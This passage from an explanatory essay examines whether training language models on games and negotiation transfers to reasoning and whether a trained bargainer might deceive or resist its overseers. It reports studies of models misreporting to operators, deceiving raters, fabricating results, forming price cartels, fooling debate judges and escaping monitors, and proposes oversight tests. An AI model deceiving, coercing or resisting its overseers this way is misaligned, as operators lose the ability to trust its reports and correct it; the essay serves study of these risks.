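Only the last 2.4 points came from a stage that rewarded the model for beating an opponent, and competition may not have caused even that gain. Li and colleagues did not test RL on non-game tasks, which might have added as much. They also used the best of several saved versions from each self-play run, but only the final version from imitation training. This somewhat favors self-play, though the model scored above its starting point at every stage they tested.

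The gain also depended heavily on the algorithm. The model gained 2.4 points with a new method that estimates the average reward by pooling information across similar games. With SPIRAL's method, the same model playing the same games gained only 0.2 points, and two of the other three models gained nothing or got worse. Since the opponents and games stayed the same, this suggests that competition itself wasn't the main cause of the gain, though a poor algorithm can also fail to learn from good experience.

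MARSHAL provides a different kind of evidence, because Hanabi involves no competition at all. Yuan and colleagues put their agents into two systems in which several copies of a model work on a problem. In one the copies debate, and in the other, called AutoGen, they cooperate. The average scores on the seven tests were:

| Games used in training | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 79.1 |
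| Tic-tac-toe | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 75.2 | 80.3 |
| All three | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and that cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. The debate scores fit this claim, but in AutoGen, the competitive game Kuhn poker helped exactly as much as the cooperative game Hanabi. Differences of about a point are also unreliable, because one of the seven tests has only 30 questions and a single answer on it moves the average by half a point. It is safer to conclude that practice in any of these games helped a little.

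A language model may not need to play games itself to learn skills that transfer to other tasks. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate programs, similar to AlphaZero, to play board games. They turned the programs' searches into written explanations that compare the chosen move with an alternative and follow the opponent's likely reply. A language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, then learned from these texts without competing. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in games left out of training rose from 15% to 45%. Competition still helped to produce the training material, because the game programs had learned by playing against themselves.

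This seems to conflict with SPIRAL, where self-play beat imitation by 4.8 points on the same starting model. But the two imitation methods used different teachers and texts, and a model may learn more from a search program's comparison of alternatives than from another language model's account of its own moves.

### Longer reasoning, better format or a weak start

If most of the gain doesn't come from competition, it may come from game training making models write more before they answer. The evidence for this is mixed. MARSHAL penalizes long responses, and its agents still improved. Without the penalty, the tic-tac-toe agent wrote 15% more and got worse at Hanabi, partly because it lost twice as many games by running out of space. Length may have mattered in GameSmith, though. Li and colleagues list 40,042 non-game solutions and 8,208 game records for what they describe as the same total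 amount of text. If those are the final counts, the average game record was about five times as long, and practice at sustained reasoning could explain some of the games' advantage.

The copy that learned moves without reasoning began 99.9% of its responses with the answer, and its score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. Some written reasoning was therefore essential to the gain, and learning to put an answer in the right format was not enough.

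Format can still account for part of a base model's improvement, because base models often fail to finish an answer or to present it in a way the grading software recognizes. The starting score also depends on how the test is run. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 73.4% on the set of 500 mathematics problems, while Li and colleagues measured it at 63.2%, a difference about as large as SPIRAL's average gain.

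SPIRAL's results in games support the same conclusion. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games, while a program choosing random moves won 24.5%. The model probably lost many games by making illegal moves. In Pig Dice, a dice game it never practiced, its win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8% after training on all three games. But the ordinary instruction-following version of the model won 97.6% with no game training. Across six games, that version won an average of 57.6%, compared with 59.5% for the SPIRAL-trained model. Ordinary instruction training evidently provides much of what the base model learned from games.

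This would explain why game training helps base models so much more than others. SPIRAL added 1.4 points to a model that had already learned to reason, and MARSHAL added about 2. The leading models of 2026 have had far more training in reasoning, so there is little reason to expect that training on games like tic-tac-toe would add ten points to their scores.

Training may also make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves each in 20% of its attempts. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 20% to 50%. But if a model gets 16 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, the old model has a 97% chance of solving each problem, while the new one solves only the first.

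*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports this kind of test on Absolute Zero Reasoner, a model that learns by setting itself coding problems and solving them. The model beat its base model when both had few attempts but did worse when both had many. The result gives no sign of new abilities, but it doesn't show that any were lost, because the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant.

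Chae and colleagues also argue theoretically that this training cannot produce solutions that have zero probability under the base model. The argument has limited force in practice, because almost no solution has a probability of exactly zero, and making a one-in-a-billion solution common would look very much like a new ability. Their experiments also had no opponent trying to win, so they only suggest what may be happening in SPIRAL. The reasoning scores reported for the game-trained models mostly measure success in a single attempt, so they cannot show whether training added new abilities or made existing solutions more likely.

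### Reasoning scores and bluffing

The wind test and the five tasks after hide-and-seek measured skills that need no opponent. The studies of language models concentrated on general reasoning, but most of them also tested the models in other games:

| Method | Tests of general reasoning | Tests against opponents in other games |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | Three new games, including one about deception |
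| MARSHAL | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | Connect Four and Leduc poker |
| Stratagem | Mathematics, science, general knowledge, code | None among the main tests |
| GameSmith | Mathematics, knowledge, logic, spatial tasks | New versions of grid, betting and trading games |
| Self-play search distillation | Mathematics | Board games left out of training |

SPIRAL's deception game is the most relevant to persuasion. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of two statements is true and tries to make the other choose the false one. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 49.6% of games, a copy trained only on negotiation won 82.8%, and a copy trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no lying, won 79.9%. Practice at negotiation in particular therefore accounts for at most about three of the 33 points gained. The copy trained on negotiation may still have had a small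 real advantage, since it won 55.8% of games in direct matches against the copies trained only on tic-tac-toe or poker.

MARSHAL's results in Leduc poker, which none of its agents had practiced, allow a similar comparison. On the normalized scale, the untrained model scored about 26. Training on tic-tac-toe raised this to 43, training on Hanabi to 46 and training on Kuhn poker to 63. Neither tic-tac-toe nor Hanabi involves betting, but training on either produced about half the Kuhn poker agent's gain. The other half of that gain is better evidence that something specific to poker carried over, though this could be as simple as knowing when a hand is too weak to call.

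It is not evidence of bluffing, because the opponent in this test played close to an equilibrium. Kuhn poker shows why. Each player puts in one chip and gets one of three cards, and a bet costs one more chip. Suppose the first player has the jack, the lowest card. Checking and then giving up loses one chip. If the player bluffs instead, an equilibrium opponent with the king always calls, which costs two chips. An opponent with the queen calls a third of the time and folds otherwise, which averages

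⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × (+1) = 0

The opponent is equally likely to have either card, so bluffing also loses one chip on average. A model gets the same score against this opponent whether it always or never bluffs with the jack. To measure bluffing, researchers would need to test the model against opponents that fold too often or too rarely and check whether it adjusts.

A model's reasoning scores can rise while its poker play gets worse. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, SPIRAL training raised Qwen3-4B's average on the reasoning tests from 60.7 to 63.8. But the model's average loss to the equilibrium policy when moving first also rose, from 0.15 to 0.30 chips a game in Kuhn poker, one of SPIRAL's training games, and from 0.63 to 0.87 in Leduc poker. The prompts differed from those in SPIRAL's training, which may have hurt the model's play.

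GameSmith's tests in new versions of its games suggest that bargaining can improve while reasoning hardly changes. The opponent was the instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B, and each match was the best of three games. After imitating the teacher in SPIRAL's three games, the small model won 32.7% of its trading matches. Self-play in those games raised this to 51.0%, but raised the average on the reasoning tests by only 1.9 points. The new versions still resembled the negotiation game from training, and players chose trades from a menu instead of persuading each other. The result shows that bargaining skill transferred to a game with different rules, but that game is much closer to the training game than a salary negotiation is.

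### A Diplomacy player in customer support

The media and software company Every has reported that a language model it trained on Diplomacy also got better at customer support. This is plausible because Diplomacy requires long conversations with people who want different things. But the evidence is a single experiment reported by the company that ran it, and it supports a claim about general competence more than one about adversarial skill. A support agent has to follow a policy, keep track of a problem over many messages and avoid mistakes, and a model could improve at all of this without getting better at outwitting an opponent.

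To credit the gain to Diplomacy, researchers would need to compare the model with at least two more copies trained for as long, one on a cooperative game and one on ordinary conversations. They would need a different task to test adversarial skill, such as handling customers who try to talk the agent into refunds they are not owed.

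## Judging whether a trained negotiator could resist its overseers

A customer pushing for a refund is still a counterparty. Some people worry that an agent trained to get its way with counterparties could use the same skill on its overseers, who can correct it or switch it off. The argument has five steps:

1. Training makes the agent better at bargaining.
2. The skill works on parties the agent did not meet in training.
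3. An overseer is one of those parties.
4. The agent has something to gain by resisting its overseer.
5. So the agent might use its bargaining skill to resist.

Steps 1 and 2 have fairly good support, at least when both sides are language models. For example, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer still outscored every other buyer against an unfamiliar seller. There is much less evidence for steps 3 and 4.

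Step 4 can mean two things. The agent may pursue deals as a goal, in which case an order to stop gets in its way. RL doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes rewarded actions more likely. Even without such a goal, an agent that has held out in thousands of conversations whenever somebody refused it may also hold out when its operator refuses it something. Some practice at obeying operators might remove this habit, but an agent that pursued deals as a goal might obey during that practice and still resist later, when more was at stake.

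### Skills that serve cooperation and coercion

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and colleagues, gives a general reason to take the worry seriously. It argues that coercion, which it defines as getting something from somebody through threats or force, draws on many of the same abilities as cooperation. An agent has to understand what a seller needs in order to find a deal that suits them both, but it then also knows where the seller is vulnerable. If people believe its promises, they will probably believe its threats too. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups may be a good way to teach cooperation, but that it may be hard to avoid teaching coercion as well.

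A buyer may threaten to walk away unless the price comes down, which is a normal part of haggling. An agent makes the same kind of threat when it says it will stop working unless its operator gives it wider permissions.

Dafoe and colleagues also offer the reply that when both sides get better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train stay about even. But this reply is about skills that spread widely through society, and it offers little reassurance when only one side improves. A company that trains its purchasing agent in thousands of negotiations, for example, probably won't do the same for the manager who approves the purchases. An overseer could restore some of the balance by getting help from another AI.

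### How an overseer differs from a seller

Step 3 treats an overseer as one more unfamiliar party, but overseers have powers that sellers lack. Some of these powers are worth much less if the overseer knows only what the agent reports:

| | Seller | Overseer | Overseer who relies on the agent's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Sees only the agent's messages to it | Can read the agent's records and test the agent | Sees only what the agent passes on |
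| Stopping and retraining | Can only end the talks | Can do both | Can do both, but may not know when to |
| Rules | Has to follow them | Sets them | Sets them, but can't tell if the agent follows them |
| Bargaining | Needs the buyer's agreement to sell | Can simply give an order | Can simply give an order |

Only the power to inspect disappears completely. The overseer can still stop the agent but may have no reason to. For example, a manager can cancel any purchase but is unlikely to cancel one that the agent describes as the best offer on the market.

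Whether an overseer needs to bargain with an agent depends on the overseer's alternatives. Suppose an agent saves a company $1,000 a day and a replacement would save it $950. If the replacement can start immediately, the company should give up at most $50 a day to keep the first agent working. If the replacement takes 20 days to set up, losing the first agent costs the company $20,000 before the replacement saves anything. Keeping a replacement ready therefore limits how much even an excellent bargainer can get.

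*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes such an agent as having two separate channels, one to the counterparty and one to its principal, the person or company it represents. It argues that existing benchmarks merge the two into a single user. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can be honest and useful to the counterparty but costly to the principal. A good buyer should therefore hide its price limit from the seller but disclose it to its principal.

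An agent that does this reliably already treats an overseer differently from a seller, which is a reason to doubt step 3. But Liu and colleagues rewarded their buyer only for its conversations with sellers, so their training didn't reward it for being open with an operator.

### Overseers who do not check

An overseer who can inspect the records may not do so. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulates customers who discuss a refund with a support agent and can all look up the refund policy. The skeptical customers tend to check what the agent tells them, while the most trusting check only if a claim seems outrageous.

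People who don't check may also be unable to tell from a conversation whether the agent is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were equally persuasive with true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. An operator who delegates purchases in an unfamiliar market will often have little confidence in their own answers.

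*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) shows how training can go wrong with overseers of this kind. Its agents did role-playing, shopping and search tasks, and the raters saw only some of the agents' actions. Some models deceived the raters even before they were trained with RL for task success. That training raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, because actions the raters couldn't see helped the agents succeed.

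The paper's own training method reduced deception to nearly 0%. In the shopping and search tasks, agents trained this way also completed more tasks without breaking the rules than agents trained with any of the alternatives. Training for success therefore doesn't have to produce deception. However, the agents that did deceive the raters learned to do so by training with them, so the experiment can't show whether learning to deceive a seller leads an agent to deceive its operator.

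### Can a weaker judge resist a persuasive adviser?

An overseer who can't check everything could ask a second AI to argue against the first. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

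Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both methods with questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The advisers and debaters could read the stories and quote from them. The judges' accuracy was:

| Help available | Language model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
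| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that seemed most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate when they heard two debaters, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. The effect also appeared with judges whose preferences had not been used to choose the arguments. This is fairly direct evidence that greater persuasive ability can make an overseer who hears only one side less accurate.

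In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained one small model as a debater and another as an adviser. Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Adviser training made the judge believe the adviser more often, up from 36% of the time to about 50%, but didn't make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted the story about twice as much as before, while the trained adviser quoted it less and mostly repeated the same quotations.

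They also measured how well success with the training judge predicted success with a different one. Across versions of the model from different stages of training, the correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers. Much of what the adviser learned therefore seems to have been specific to its judge. That is reassuring if the overseer is new, but less so if the overseer's own approval provides the reward in training, because an adviser that learns to fool that overseer doesn't need a skill that transfers.

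In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and, in debate, the critic earned 0.25. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was rewarded for matching the true answers.

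Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's replies. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long replies and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

Other recent results on whether debate helps judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps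 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did better with debate.

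Debate could therefore help an operator decide whether a supplier's offer is as good as the buyer says. The critic is as persuasive as the buyer, so their skills partly cancel out, as Dafoe and colleagues' reply requires. But debate is a way to decide questions that have a right answer. If an operator has already ordered the agent to abandon a deal, the operator needs that order to take effect, and winning an argument doesn't give the agent the power to prevent that.

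### Rating both sides of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight itself as a game. Every language model gets one Elo rating as the overseer and another as the agent trying to defeat oversight. They used four games:

- Mafia, a hidden-role game similar to Werewolf
- debate, in which the judge is the overseer
- a game in which one model hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it
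- a role-played story in which an AI tries to escape from a company and a monitor tries to stop it

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability. The expected pattern has three parts. A model that is too weak to play gains nothing from small improvements, a stronger one improves steadily with general ability, and one that already plays perfectly has nothing left to gain. In the middle part, the rating in a game is

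E = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where g is general ability, g₁ is the level at which improvement starts, E₁ is the rating at that level, and α is how many points each point of general ability adds. Suppose the two roles are evenly matched when both models have the same general ability, and the overseer is 400 points weaker. If α is 1 in both roles, the overseer wins 9% of games. If α is 0.5, the gap in the game is only 200 points and the overseer wins 24%.

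How much skill improved with model strength differed a lot between the games. In the main debate test, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. In Mafia, stronger models were better at both deceiving and catching the deceiver, and catching improved faster. The Among Us experiment showed the opposite pattern, though its mixed teams may have hidden differences in detection.

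Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. When the final agent was 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape story. Even the debate figure is not very encouraging, since a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. In the escape story, stronger models were hardly any better at escaping, so the 9.4% probably reflects how much the game favored the escaping side.

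The games are also quite artificial. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and they had to leave out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play. Their ratings follow general ability, so they don't isolate the effect of training a model to bargain. To measure that effect, researchers could rate the same model before and after that training. If its rating for defeating oversight rose by 100 points, an overseer who had been evenly matched with it would then win 36% of games.

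### Moloch's Bargain

No experiment has settled whether a trained negotiator would try to resist its overseers, but several have measured whether competitive training makes models less honest with other people.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other also taught it to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the source material, and people confirmed that these checks were accurate. The table shows the percentage of messages that it flagged:

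| Problem | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Predicting thoughts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming more popular and more accurate.

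In sales, Qwen misrepresented the product in only about five more pitches per thousand after the first kind of training, a relative increase of 57%. Its win rate was only 0.08 percentage points above an even split, so the extra misrepresentation can't have been a side effect of selling better. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to show how much.

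El and Zou's headline figures overstate how closely success and dishonesty are linked. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

The increase in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred Llama's pitches from after training to those from before it 56% of the time. But El and Zou measured only how honest the models were with their audiences, so their results don't show whether the models would also mislead the company that deployed them.

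*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with RL to maximize its own profit made it a stronger but less honest negotiator, whether it trained as the buyer or the seller. The reward did not favor deception, and the training penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. The paper concludes that developers need honesty constraints or similar measures before they deploy negotiators trained this way.

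Untrained models can also deceive often in competitive settings. In bidding games described in *Evolving Deception* (2026), five leading models had deception rates of 84% to 94% when their instructions did not mention deception. A high rate after training is therefore weak evidence about the training's effect unless researchers also test the model before training.

Asking an agent what it would do could also badly understate what it does. In *FraudBench*, Kolt (2026) gave 20 language models business situations based on American court cases. Without added pressure, the models recommended or committed fraud in 3.0% of cases when advising a user, 14.7% when drafting a message for the user to send and 21.4% when acting directly. Instructions to obey the law reduced fraud, and instructions to maximize profit increased it.

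### Emergent misalignment

A model that learns to lie to sellers could also start lying to its operators if narrow training changes its behavior more broadly. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AI should enslave humans. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), about 20% of its responses on unrelated tasks were misaligned, up from 0% before the training.

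Later work suggests that the effect is real but varies across behaviors and models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several kinds of behavior separately and found that deception rose most consistently across models. It also found that two models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in different ways, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict a model's alignment on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training. The effect therefore depends on the original model as well as the training data.

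In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended on superficial features of the training text. After the researchers evened out those features, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. The researchers conclude that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied.

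It is unclear what this means for a trained buyer. Its bluffs are false statements, so training on them might make deception more likely elsewhere. But many people accept some bluffing as part of haggling, while people who ask for working code don't expect a hidden security hole. A model might therefore associate bluffing with haggling rather than with being a dishonest assistant. The experiments on insecure code don't test this, and they trained models to imitate examples rather than rewarding them for getting a good price.

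### Are agents that deceive suppliers honest with their operators?

Business simulations are closer to the question because the agent deals with suppliers and rivals on somebody's behalf. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and that it had largely stopped using deception. It also made less money. A newer model, Fable 5, partly returned to the old behavior, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. Despite its dishonesty, it finished behind both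 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when the three competed directly.

Fable 5 still refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so a model that lies to suppliers won't necessarily do everything that might make money. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. If so, it might be less honest with an operator who doesn't check its records than with one who does. This is a guess from one evaluation, and the model knew it was in a simulation.

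Results for Claude Opus 5 can differ greatly between tests. Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Within days, there were reports that it had colluded with rivals in the vending simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. These findings can both be true, because a model can be honest in most settings and dishonest when it is competing for money.

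The operator in these simulations wants money, and a lie that lowers a supplier's price serves that aim, so not all of this behavior is disloyal. The final bank balance doesn't show whether the agent would describe its methods truthfully if the operator asked.

There is some evidence of agents deceiving the people they work for. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI agents also able to lie and scheme* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, describes agents that lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender. In a separate case, agents made up results and files to hide their failure to complete a task. The two cases don't show whether an agent that does one is more likely to do the other.

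The simulated trading firm in *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) would be a good place to test this. Two traders get private tips that are right 70% of the time, and each decides whether to share its tip with the other. They then trade and tell a manager what positions they hold. The software records the real positions, which the manager can't see, so researchers can identify every false report without relying on anyone's judgment. They could add an outside supplier to this firm and count each trader's lies to the supplier and to the manager. If the traders that lied most to the supplier were no less honest with the manager than the other traders, step 3 would look weaker.

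### A hypothetical assessment

Suppose a company has trained a language model to buy office equipment. The model scores 0.70 with the seller it trained against and averages 0.45 with six held-out sellers, where an untrained copy averages 0.15. Much of its skill transfers to new sellers, so there is reason to investigate whether it could use that skill on an overseer. If it had averaged only 0.15 with the held-out sellers, it would have had little general bargaining skill to use.

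The company then gives both copies four tests, with 200 trials of each. In every trial, the agent is negotiating with a held-out seller and receives a message from its operator:

| The operator's request | What counts as a failure | Untrained copy | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State your price limit | A wrong answer or a refusal | 2% | 3% |
| Report how the negotiation went | A false statement | 6% | 19% |
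| Abandon the deal | Any further offer to the seller | 4% | 4% |
| Hand over to a replacement agent | Missing notes, or demands before handing over | 1% | 1% |

The first result means little until the company also checks what the agent tells sellers, because an agent that told everybody its limit would also pass the operator's test, though it would be a bad buyer. If the untrained copy reveals its limit to 30% of sellers who ask and the trained copy to only 4%, the trained copy has learned to keep the limit from sellers but not from its operator, which would lower concern.

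The increase in false reports from 12 to 38 in 200 trials would raise concern. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trained copy might just be making more mistakes. The company can check this by counting how many of the errors make the agent's results look better. Careless errors should make the results look worse about as often as better. If 34 of the 38 false statements made the trained copy look better, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

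Bargaining may still not be the cause. The company should train a third copy for just as long on a task with no counterparty, such as mathematics problems. If that copy also made false statements in about 19% of its reports, RL in general would be the more likely explanation. If its rate stayed near 6%, the company would have good reason to suspect the bargaining training. A fourth copy, trained to bargain with a penalty for lying, would show whether the problem can be avoided and how much avoiding it would reduce the surplus.

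The results for abandoned deals and replacement are reassuring, but they can't rule out rare failures. Even if the trained copy had obeyed in all 200 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, it would make about 15 further offers over 1,000 canceled deals. The trials should include deals that are nearly complete and very profitable, where the agent has the most to lose by stopping. An agent that objects once and then obeys has not failed, since the operator may want to know that the price is unusually good.

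These four tests measure propensity. To measure ability, the company can instruct both copies to persuade somebody playing the operator to reverse a cancellation. Suppose they succeed this often:

| What the operator sees | Untrained copy | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's messages | 20% | 35% |
| The full record as well | 8% | 9% |

In this case, the bargaining skill transfers to an overseer, but access to the record removes nearly all of the advantage. The company could then reduce the risk by giving its managers the record, however inclined the agent is to resist them. The result would be more worrying if the trained copy kept its lead with operators who could see the full record. It would be more worrying still if versions from later in training, which bargain better, also persuaded more operators and made more false reports. The people playing the operator should include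 some who know the market well, because confident people are harder to mislead.

The test should also be hard for the agent to recognize. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation, and an agent might also behave better in a test than in use. One precaution is to use real purchasing records and place the operator's requests among ordinary ones.

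If the trained copy fails the reporting test, the company may retrain it on examples of honest reports and run the test again. Passing the second time would be weaker evidence, because the agent has practiced on that kind of question. The defended Go programs did well against the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones, so the company would need new tests, preferably written by people who had no part in the retraining.
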